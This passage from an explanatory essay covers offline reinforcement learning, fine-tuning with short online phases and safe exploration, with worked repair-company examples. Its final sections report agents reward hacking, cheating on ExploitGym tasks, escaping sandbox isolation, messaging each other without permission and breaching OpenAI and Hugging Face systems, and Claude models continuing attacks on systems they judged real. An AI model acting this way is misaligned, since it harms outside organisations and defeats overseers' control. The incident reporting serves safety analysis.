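where E is the Bellman error, the average squared gap between the learned values and their ideal targets. In a ten-step task with C = 100 and a Bellman error of one in a million, the shortfall is at most 0.2. If C is 10,000, it could be 2. Chen and Jiang's version says how much data a developer needs: the amount grows in proportion to C, and halving the permitted shortfall quadruples it.

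Requiring the log to cover every policy is demanding. In the corridor of 100 rooms with ten doors each, an agent that picks doors at random gets through 16 rooms once in 10^16 attempts, so C is at least 10^16. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a pessimistic learner only needs the log to cover what one good policy would do. The coefficient C* measures this coverage. If one attempt in ten comes from an expert who walks straight to the end, C* is at most 10, however rarely the other attempts reach the later rooms.

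In a bandit problem with N logged choices, the pessimistic learner of Rashidinejad and colleagues falls short of the best action by about √(C*/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the log has 100,000 requests and 1% of them used the best procedure, C* is 100 and the shortfall is about three percentage points. A learner that simply picks the procedure with the best record can do far worse. They describe a case where one action always earns 0.5 and makes up most of the log, while the others earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others was tried only once and earned 1, its record is perfect and the learner chooses it.

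When the best action makes up more than half of the log, copying the most common action is simpler than pessimism and works better. The chance of error then shrinks exponentially as the log grows. But this rule fails completely when the best action is in the minority, and a developer who has only the log may not know which case applies. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in a bandit problem, no single penalty size is optimal in both cases.

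### A frozen policy that always picks its favourite

If a frozen agent always uses the standard procedure, the other nine procedures never appear in its log. If one of them is better, C* is infinite and none of the guarantees above apply.

The neglected procedure might fix 90% of machines in one possible world and 50% in another, while the standard procedure fixes 80% in both. If the agent uses only the standard procedure, its log will show an 80% success rate in either world. Any training algorithm that uses only this log must therefore treat the two worlds alike, however many requests the log contains. Staying with the standard procedure gives up ten percentage points in the first world, and switching loses 30 in the second.

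Randomness in the environment is no substitute for trying other actions. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this with a version of the Atari games that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen. This had no substantial effect on the passive learner, but more randomness in the agent's own choices did help.

Random trials solve this, and they can be much rarer than in the first repair example, which used one request in ten. If the company uses one request in a thousand, a million requests produce about 100 trials of each procedure and about 70 fewer successful repairs. A hundred trials are usually enough to notice that a procedure fixes 90% of machines instead of 80%. Language models' outputs already vary somewhat, since developers usually have them sample from a range of likely outputs instead of always giving the most likely one, but an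 approach that the model almost never takes will hardly appear in the log.

Occasional randomness works less well when an improvement requires several changes at once. Suppose the agent picks at random among ten actions on 10% of its steps, so it makes any particular change to its usual choice 1% of the time. A million jobs then contain about 10,000 examples of a particular single change, 100 of a particular pair, and one of a particular set of three. The developer can add individually useful changes one release at a time, but may never find those that help only in combination.

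### Why good features are not enough

The premise might still hold in more cases if the agent understood the task well enough to generalise from what the log covers to what it doesn't. Theorists have studied an idealised version of this idea, and their worst-case results are discouraging.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the learner has d features describing each state and action, that the value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and that the log covers every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. These conditions make learning easy in ordinary prediction, which is the same problem with only one step. But with H steps, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples just to estimate how good a given policy is, or about ten billion samples for 20 features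 and ten steps.

Errors multiply because the learner works out the value of an early step from its estimates for later ones. When the log's mix of situations differs from the new policy's, each step backwards can magnify the error. In this example, each extra step multiplies the amount of data needed by ten. This happens even without a vast environment, since the example has only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H. The same difficulty applies to finding a good policy. It also limits safety testing, because a developer who hopes to check a new version against old logs before letting it act is trying to solve the problem that Wang and colleagues prove hard.

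Their log covers the features well but may cover the states badly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning can be hard even when the log covers the states well. In its construction, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16, and the learner knows that the value function of any policy is one of only two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. This happens because the log includes states that no policy can reach, and the learner can't distinguish that irrelevant data from the data that matters. The paper also proves a somewhat weaker result for logs that real policies produced.

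These are worst cases, and there are ways around them. One is to require completeness, a stronger condition on the learner's candidate value functions under which updating any candidate with the Bellman formula gives another candidate. Chen and Jiang's guarantee relies on this. Adding a single function to the set can break completeness, so a larger network doesn't necessarily satisfy it better. Another way is to use a simulator that can start from the situations in the log, which makes the problem in Foster and colleagues' first result solvable with known methods. Chen and Jiang also prove that a reasonable amount of data is enough, if it covers the problem well, when the learner learns a model of how the world works and the true model is among its candidates.

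### The same fault in learned models of the world

When a policy practises in a learned model, as BREMEN's does, extrapolation error shifts to the model's predictions. Suppose no technician in the log ran the pump in reverse, and the model wrongly predicts that doing so clears every blockage. The policy will learn to reverse the pump for every blockage. Matsushima and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit such errors wherever the model has too little data, and they designed BREMEN to limit this.

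They support the design with a bound from earlier work by Janner and colleagues. If R is the largest possible reward per step, then

true return ≥ return in the model − [2γR(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rε_π/(1 − γ)].

The model's error, ε_m, measures how far its predictions are from the truth in the states the recorded policy visits. The policy shift, ε_π, measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the recorded policy's. Both range from 0 to 1. The square of 1 − γ appears because an error at one imagined step puts the policy in the wrong state for all later steps.

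With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10. For a model error of 0.01, the bound allows the following gaps between the imagined return and the real one:

| Policy shift (ε_π) | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 21.8 |

A policy that changes 5% of its behaviour gets no guarantee, even from a model that is 99% accurate in familiar situations. This is why BREMEN starts each round from an imitation of the recorded policy and limits the size of every update. Matsushima and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, these two measures limit how far the policy can shift, and that this limit rises with each further update. The bound is very pessimistic, though. BREMEN's robots learned to run in five to ten deployments, which the bound alone would give little reason to expect.

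### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

The main algorithms for offline learning have changed less than the benchmarks used to test them. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents BCQ, CQL and IQL among the major algorithms, along with newer policies built on generative models. The 2021 paper on IQL reported results on D4RL, then a standard benchmark. Researchers now also use OGBench, a larger benchmark originally designed for agents that must reach a given goal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses ten OGBench environments, five for locomotion and five for object manipulation. Each has five goals, for a total of 50 tasks.

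Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of algorithms, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, training more than 160,000 policies on 114 datasets with both offline reinforcement learning and imitation. No algorithm dominated; the strongest were often close on average, but different ones led in different environments. Careful tuning of the training settings frequently changed the ranking, and different choices of datasets could lead to conflicting conclusions.

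So the second premise holds with a qualification. Offline methods can improve on the policy that produced the log, but a company can't tell from published rankings which method will do best on its own data. It could train several candidates and compare them on the log, which is easy when the task is a single choice and the log includes random trials, but can be extremely hard when the task is long. Omi and colleagues offer some help with a simple way to derive default settings that work well across environments. Otherwise the company has to compare the candidates by letting them act. In the repair example, giving each of five candidates 1,000 requests would use only 0.5% of the million.

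## Adding a short online phase after offline training

When a developer compares candidates by letting them act, the trials also produce new data that the developer can train on before choosing a version to release. The third premise is that a short period of such trials closes most of the gap that logs leave. Researchers use the term "offline-to-online fine-tuning" for offline training followed by such a period. The trials supply on-policy data, which come from the policy being trained.

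### An early measurement with robot arms

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of a short online phase on seven robot arms that learned to pick objects out of a bin. The algorithm, also called QT-Opt, learns a value function from camera images, with a reward of 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing. After training on 580,000 recorded grasps, the robots succeeded in 87% of attempts on objects that were not in the training data. After about 28,000 more grasps, collected on-policy, success rose to 96%.

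Adding 5% more data removed more than two-thirds of the failures. The new grasps covered a smaller variety of objects than the log did, so variety doesn't explain the gain. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the fresh trials quickly corrected overly optimistic estimates, which offline training alone can't do.

A company whose log comes from a single frozen policy should expect a worse result from offline training than this 87%, though. The log used here came from several experiments over four months, each of which reused the data from the one before. A simple script that succeeded 15–30% of the time made the first grasps, and the researchers switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50% of the time.

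### Why performance falls when the trials begin

The switch to online training often goes badly at first. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes cases of "policy collapse", where performance drops sharply early in the online phase. There are three main causes, which tend to occur together.

One problem is that pessimistic values are on the wrong scale. Suppose pessimistic training gives the standard repair procedure a value of 0.5, although it fixes 80% of machines, and gives another procedure a value of 0.3, although it fixes 70%. The agent tries the other procedure a few times at random, and that procedure's estimate rises to about 0.7. The standard procedure's estimate is still 0.5, so the agent switches to the worse procedure. It may not switch back until new trials have corrected the standard procedure's estimate too.

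*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the success rate of the pessimistic method CQL fell when the online phase began in a simulated task where a robot picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. The success rate recovered while CQL's value estimates rose to their true range, and the agent spent those trials relearning what it could already do.

The second cause is that new trials lead to situations that are rare in the log. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) stopped using the log once the online phase began. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL and IQL fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. The value network's errors on the new data stayed small, but its errors on the old data grew, because training on the new situations overwrote what it had learned about the old ones.

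Bootstrapping makes this worse. Suppose a fresh trial earns no immediate reward and leads to an unfamiliar situation whose true value is 8, but pessimistic training has rated it at 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the action is 1.8 instead of 7.2. That low value then goes into the targets for earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". It is the reverse of the inflation that occurs when an offline learner has no pessimism.

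The third cause is that the policy is trained on the value estimates. While the estimates are wrong, each update moves the policy away from its original behaviour, which may be lost by the time they recover. Zhou and colleagues call a drop in performance "unlearning" if the agent may recover from it and "forgetting" if recovery is nearly impossible. They think some unlearning may be unavoidable, since in some tasks a tiny change in an action turns success into failure.

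Keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour prevents the drop but also slows improvement. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested an offline method that estimates which behaviour produced the data and penalises departures from it. During the online phase, the data became a mixture of old and new behaviour, the estimate got worse, and the policy improved very slowly. With a looser penalty, performance dropped at the switch to online training instead.

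A drop in performance matters less in the company's workshop than on customers' machines, where it leads to flooded kitchens. In the workshop it uses up time and parts, and the developer can save a copy of the agent at every stage and release whichever one tests best.

### Four remedies

Nair and colleagues proposed AWAC, which trains the policy to imitate the actions in both the old and new data, weighting each action by exp(A/λ). A is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation, and λ is a setting. With λ = 0.1, an action with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −0.1 gets 0.37, so the policy copies the better action about seven times as strongly. This keeps the policy near the data without a separate estimate of the behavior that produced the data.

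In one test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to turn a pen to a given position. The log held 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy that imitated them. AWAC solved the task after 120,000 new steps, or about 20 minutes of movement. It also improved steadily on three real robots, which turned a valve, opened a drawer and repositioned an object.

Cal-QL, the method of Nakamoto and colleagues, is a one-line code change to CQL that corrects the scale of the values before the online phase starts. It stops pushing the learned policy's value down once that value reaches the average reward that the recorded behaviour went on to earn from the same situation. In the repair example, suppose the recorded jobs succeeded 78% of the time. The estimate for the standard procedure then can't fall to 0.5, so a procedure that fixes 70% of machines no longer looks like an improvement, while one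 that fixes 90% still does.

The comparison covered 11 simulated tasks, including steering a four-legged robot through a maze and operating a kitchen. The highest possible score is 100. Regret is averaged over the online phase and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst.

| Method | Score after offline training | Score after online phase | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
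| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| AWAC | 16 | 20 | 0.82 |
| SAC, untrained at the start, with the log | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| SAC, untrained at the start, without the log | – | 4 | 0.96 |

IQL had the best score after offline training but finished well behind Cal-QL, so a developer who plans an online phase shouldn't choose a method by its offline score alone. Some failures also don't show up in the averages. On the pen task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 during the online phase, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. In a separate test, the floor helped most when the log was narrow. When the log covered the task broadly, CQL's values were already on about the right scale, and CQL and Cal-QL performed similarly.

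RLPD, from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), skips offline training. The agent starts untrained and learns from the log and fresh trials at the same time. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning that builds on RLPD, lists the three changes RLPD makes to a standard algorithm. RLPD draws half of each training batch from the log and half from fresh trials, makes many updates per step of movement, and normalises the signals inside the value network to keep those updates stable.

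Researchers disagree about whether this beats offline training followed by an online phase. Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD learned faster than Cal-QL in three environments. When Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same network design as RLPD and 20 updates per step, it generally matched or outperformed RLPD, with lower regret. Much of RLPD's advantage may therefore come from its frequent updates. RLPD also requires an untrained agent to act, which is fine in a workshop but not in a customer's home. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the fixed half-and-half mixture for ignoring which recorded steps are useful to the policy at its current stage, and proposes choosing them actively.

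WSRL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, discards the log after offline training. The trained policy first acts for 5,000 warm-up steps with its weights frozen. The algorithm then trains on those steps and on new trials, using a standard online method with no pessimism. The warm-up data cover the situations that this policy reaches, so training the value network on them prevents the downward spiral. Performance still drops at first but recovers quickly.

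One test of WSRL used a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. After offline training on about 17,000 recorded steps, the arm succeeded from 13 of 20 starting positions. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of learning, it succeeded from all 20. SERL, given the same recorded steps, succeeded from none after 50 minutes. This is a small test on one task, but a good example of a short online phase.

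WSRL is convenient for a developer who already has a frozen agent deployed, because the agent's recent log is the same kind of data as the warm-up. Warm-up steps worked better than an equal number of steps from the original log. But recent logs can't replace the whole online phase. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained a copy of an Atari agent only on data from the frozen original, the copy's performance collapsed. In WSRL, the new weights soon control the robot, so their mistakes show up in the data.

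### Robots retrained between rounds of trials

The updates don't have to happen during the trials. The company Physical Intelligence trains its robot policy π∗0.6 in rounds, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe. The policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It starts from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, followed by further demonstrations of the particular task. Each round then has four steps:

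1. The policy attempts the task many times with fixed weights. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
3. The algorithm labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold. It always labels experts' corrections "positive".
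4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When it next goes to work, the developer sets the label to "positive".

The value function predicts the outcome of the recorded behaviour without taking a maximum over untried actions, so it avoids the main source of extrapolation error. In step 4, the researchers restart from the original pre-trained model instead of the previous round's version. They found this helps prevent drift over several rounds.

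Two rounds were enough for large gains. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round had 300 attempts on four robots, without expert corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a position in which the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. For making espresso and folding more varied laundry, the trials on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

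Assembling cardboard boxes was harder. Each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with expert corrections. The number of successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. A developer would have been right not to release the first retrained version, but its results didn't show that retraining doesn't work. The two rounds' 1,920 attempts would take 320 hours of robot time at ten minutes each, which is the time limit for a success.

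Amin and colleagues also trained policies with two established methods, PPO and AWR, on the same data for the T-shirt task. Neither method improved much on the starting policy, so the benefit of fresh data depended heavily on the training method.

These results support retraining in batches, but they don't show how it compares with constant updating. Amin and colleagues chose batches "out of convenience" and consider updating during the trials promising future work. Their method also explores very little, relying on random variation in the policy and on experts' corrections to find new solutions. They consider this reasonable when the starting policy already acts sensibly.

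### When fresh trials add little

*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) cites several experiments in which combining logs with fresh trials worked better than using either alone, and notes that theory has lagged behind these results. One theoretical question is when a developer with a decent policy should explore at all. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) formalises this question with a learner that has a good initial policy and must find a near-optimal one in as few attempts as possible. The learner could explore, or it could keep running the initial policy unchanged and learn offline from the resulting log.

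In a simple comparison based on the repair example, trying all ten procedures equally often helps only if the initial policy uses the best procedure on less than 10% of requests. For a given accuracy, a pessimistic learner needs data in proportion to C*, which measures how thinly the log covers the best procedure. If the initial policy uses the best procedure on half of requests, C* is 2. Trying all ten equally would raise it to 10, so the learner would need five times as much data. If the initial policy uses the best procedure on only 1% of requests, C* is 100, and trying all ten equally would require a tenth of the data.

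*Hybrid RL* (2022) analyses an algorithm that uses both sources. In each round, the algorithm, Hy-Q, fits a value function to the log and the fresh trials together, then collects new trials by taking the action with the highest value. It has no pessimism, because fresh trials expose any action that it overrates. Nakamoto and colleagues restate its guarantee. Over K fresh attempts at a task of H steps, total regret grows at most in proportion to

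C × H × √(d × K × log|F|),

leaving out logarithmic factors. C measures how poorly the log covers the best policy, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and d measures how complex they are. The average regret per attempt therefore shrinks with the square root of K, and the developer needs four times as many attempts to halve it. Coverage matters more. If C is ten times larger, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many attempts, which could turn a short online phase into a very long one.

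If the log contains nothing relevant to the best policy, C is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Hy-Q alone would not necessarily fix this, because it never tries a procedure that it rates below the standard one. A short online phase can correct an agent's overconfidence without special effort, but the developer has to schedule trials to find options that the agent underrates.

Cal-QL's guarantee has an alternative form for logs of good behaviour, in which regret over K trials is at most K times the gap between the recorded behaviour and the best policy, plus a term that doesn't depend on coverage. If technicians are already within one percentage point of the best possible success rate, the first term is at most ten repairs over 1,000 trials. But the online phase can then improve on the technicians by at most one point.

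### Language models that train on their own outputs

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on preferences. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. In offline training, the model learns directly from these fixed pairs. In online training, the developer first uses the pairs to train a separate preference model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then writes new pairs of responses, the preference model labels them, and the language model learns from the labeled pairs.

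Both versions start from the same human judgements, so it isn't obvious that the online one should win. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison in which only the source of the responses differed. Both versions used the same update formula, which trains the model to increase its initial preference for the better response over the worse one by a fixed margin. The language models had 770 million parameters (weights). A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters, both to label the original pairs and to judge the final results.

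The comparison covered four datasets, for summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four, with the largest gains on summaries and helpfulness. It also generally did better when the two versions had moved equally far from the starting model. Online training had these advantages even though the search for good settings was wider for the offline version.

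They then tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** Online training might see a wider range of responses. The researchers saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and gave them to the offline version. This barely helped except on the chat dataset, although the content was identical.
- **Quality.** The original responses might be too poor to learn from. The researchers replaced them with responses from the finished online model, and the offline version improved only slightly on the starting model.
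- **Judgement.** Offline models might be worse at telling good responses from bad ones. In fact they picked the better response in 60–70% of the recorded pairs, while online models did no better than chance. The online models still wrote better responses.
- **Size.** Larger models might not need fresh outputs. The gap narrowed as the models grew to 11 billion parameters, but slowly, and it was unclear whether it would ever close.

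Using pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model did help. This suggests that the data should match what the model would currently write. A correction to a response that the model would never produce does little for the ones it does produce. But the match doesn't have to be exact. Performance held up when the researchers shuffled the saved pairs slightly, and deteriorated only with heavier shuffling. A developer can therefore probably generate responses in batches, label them, train on them and repeat. Tang and colleagues point out that offline training on a regularly refreshed dataset is effectively online training.

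The cause also varied with the training method. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the better response in each pair, the offline version with shuffled online data nearly matched the online version, so coverage explained more of the gap. They caution that they did not use state-of-the-art models. The experiments are better evidence of how a gap can arise than of how large it is for models in 2026.

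The online phase doesn't require learning from live users, because the developer can produce and grade the outputs in-house, then freeze the model and test it. On-policy training is therefore compatible with frozen deployment. A standard online run in these experiments had 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each, or 128,000 fresh pairs, and a preference model labelled all of them before anyone could have used the trained model.

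The weak point is the preference model that grades the responses. It became less accurate as training moved the language model away from the original pairs, and eventually further training made the responses worse. Tang and colleagues could see where performance peaked because they had a better way to judge responses than the preference model used in training. A company would need something similar, such as paid raters who label a sample of recent outputs. For some tasks, even good raters aren't enough. For example, nobody can tell from reading repair instructions whether the machine will still drain a month later.

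## Exploring in environments the developer runs

To learn whether a repair lasts, somebody has to carry it out and wait. The fourth premise is that the agent can do this in places the developer controls, such as a workshop or a simulation, instead of on customers' machines. This works only if what the agent learns there is useful elsewhere and any harm it causes is contained.

### An agent that must try everything

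In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a strong theoretical reason for keeping exploration out of live use. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that environments are ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and study asymptotically optimal agents, which have a particular guarantee of learning.

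Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, V(h) the discounted future reward it can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V\*(h) the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is asymptotically optimal if

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. That class is enormous. It includes worlds that change over time, and worlds where an action fails a billion times and then starts to work. In one respect, though, the standard is low. It compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a hole meets it by doing as well as anyone could in the hole.

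The proof assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly the maximum reward for ever. Suppose that in such a world the agent tries some sequence of actions 50 times and then never again. Its experience also fits an imaginary world that is identical until the 51st attempt and pays the maximum reward for ever after it. A computer could calculate this imaginary world too, so the guarantee has to hold there, but it fails because the agent never makes the 51st attempt and keeps passing up the maximum reward. The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent has to keep repeating the sequence for ever. This applies to every sequence that a computer program could specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

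If one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The agent survives only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. The agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

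### Agents that stop exploring

Ordinary agents have no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that a robot or a language model will destroy itself. The proof also gives no time limit, so the disaster could be a trillion years away.

A sensible agent can stop exploring even though it may miss out on a better option forever. In an example from the paper, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a gamble, which gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent assigns a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the gamble once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will ever come falls to about 1%. Another try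 is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does best to stay with the safe action.

A frozen agent that never experiments is in a similar position, except that its developer decided when to stop. If the developer still wants new discoveries, it is safest to look for them where mistakes are reversible. The developer can replace a ruined washing machine in a workshop or restart a simulator, so these environments are ergodic for practical purposes. But this holds only while the agent's actions have no effects outside them, because the developer can't reliably undo damage in a customer's kitchen.

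Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action it rates highest, but the more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor act instead. In the long run, it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a small test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it beat both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, the method is only as safe as the mentor, and it isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor, which may not be enough for inventing new technology.

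### Workshops, simulators and copies

A developer has several substitutes for live exploration. One is a simulator, like those in the robot experiments. If the agent works with software, the developer can run a copy of the same programs on an isolated computer. Some tasks can also be graded automatically, for instance by running a set of tests on the agent's code. The closest substitute is a staged field trial, in which a few users work with the new version under supervision before everyone else gets it.

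Even an inaccurate simulator can make most live trials unnecessary. Suppose the repair company's simulator gets each procedure's success rate wrong by up to six percentage points. It gives 86% for the standard procedure, 84% for the neglected one and at most 73% for the other eight. The true rates are 80% for the standard procedure, 90% for the neglected one and 70% for the rest, so the simulator has the top two in the wrong order. But it is accurate enough to rule out the other eight, because none of their true rates can exceed 79% and the standard procedure's can't be below 80%. The company then tries the two remaining procedures on 1,000 customers' machines each. This loses about 100 repairs compared with using the best procedure throughout, while 1,000 live trials of each of the ten would lose about 1,700.

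Simulating more repairs would not settle which of the two is better, because it would measure the simulator's rates more precisely without correcting the simulator's errors.

### How language-model agents practise

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes the company uses for some of its training and testing. These isolated virtual computers carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation, and restrict what code the model can run and what its actions can affect. Depending on the task, OpenAI may turn off internet access or let the model delegate work to other agents.

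The developer supplies a task, a sandbox and a grader, which may be a program or another model. The model attempts the task many times, and because its outputs vary, it explores different routes even without a curiosity drive. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again. This online learning happens on the developer's computers and ends before the release.

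The agent can fail as often as necessary, provided that the grader correctly distinguishes success from failure. Often the agent finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Training then makes such behaviour more likely.

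Impossible tasks cause another problem, because an agent that gets credit only for solving a task has no reason to report that it can't. Before July 2026, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a very difficult test of attacks on software. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

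### What carries over to the real world

Discoveries on a copy of a software system can apply fully to the original, because both run the same code. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. After OpenAI disclosed it, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions, so the exercise also helped protect computers outside the test environments.

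An agent's behaviour carries over from testing to deployment less reliably than a software flaw does. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT. Although the weights are the same, a developer who tests the model without those additions can badly misjudge the product.

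Sandbox tests can also miss failures that appear in actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first released to a limited group of its own employees. They ran into failures that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access, which is how a staged field trial should work.

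### What a developer cannot easily copy

Rare events are hard to reproduce because they may still be unknown. Suppose a certain repair causes an electrical fire once in 100,000 jobs. If the company does the repair 10,000 times in a workshop, there is a 90% chance that no fire occurs, while a million live jobs would cause about ten. Once the danger is known, the company can stage it in the workshop as often as it likes, but until then, the company will probably miss it in any workshop it can afford.

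People are difficult to simulate because they respond to the agent. The company could build simulated customers from old transcripts, but these would describe faults as customers did before the agent existed, whereas real customers may learn which words get them a free visit from a technician. Markets also respond to the agent. If the best procedure needs a new pump, the workshop can buy a few hundred at the normal price, but an agent that ordered 900,000 would cause shortages. Even a field trial covering 1% of requests might not reveal this, because 9,000 extra pumps might barely affect the supplier.

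Each customer's private arrangements are also difficult to reproduce. A repair firm may have its own stockroom, booking software and unwritten rules about which jobs need a manager's approval. The developer could copy all this, but it would need the firm's permission and might have to leave out confidential records. It would also need a separate environment for every customer.

Despite these gaps, the developer's environments are useful. An agent can learn to operate a booking system in a sandbox even if every firm's system is slightly different. But the developer still needs field trials or logs from live use for the skills that depend most on real people and institutions.

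### Agents that reached real systems

The fourth premise also requires the environment to contain the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking abilities of several models that had fewer safeguards than its released products. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

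The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their data missed a small part of the activity. To analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

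METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

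Warning signs had appeared by May, when agents in training runs began to communicate without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

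After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which its model Claude could have gained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Claude used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open, and did not break out of the test environment. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access.

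The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but returned to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging but notes that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

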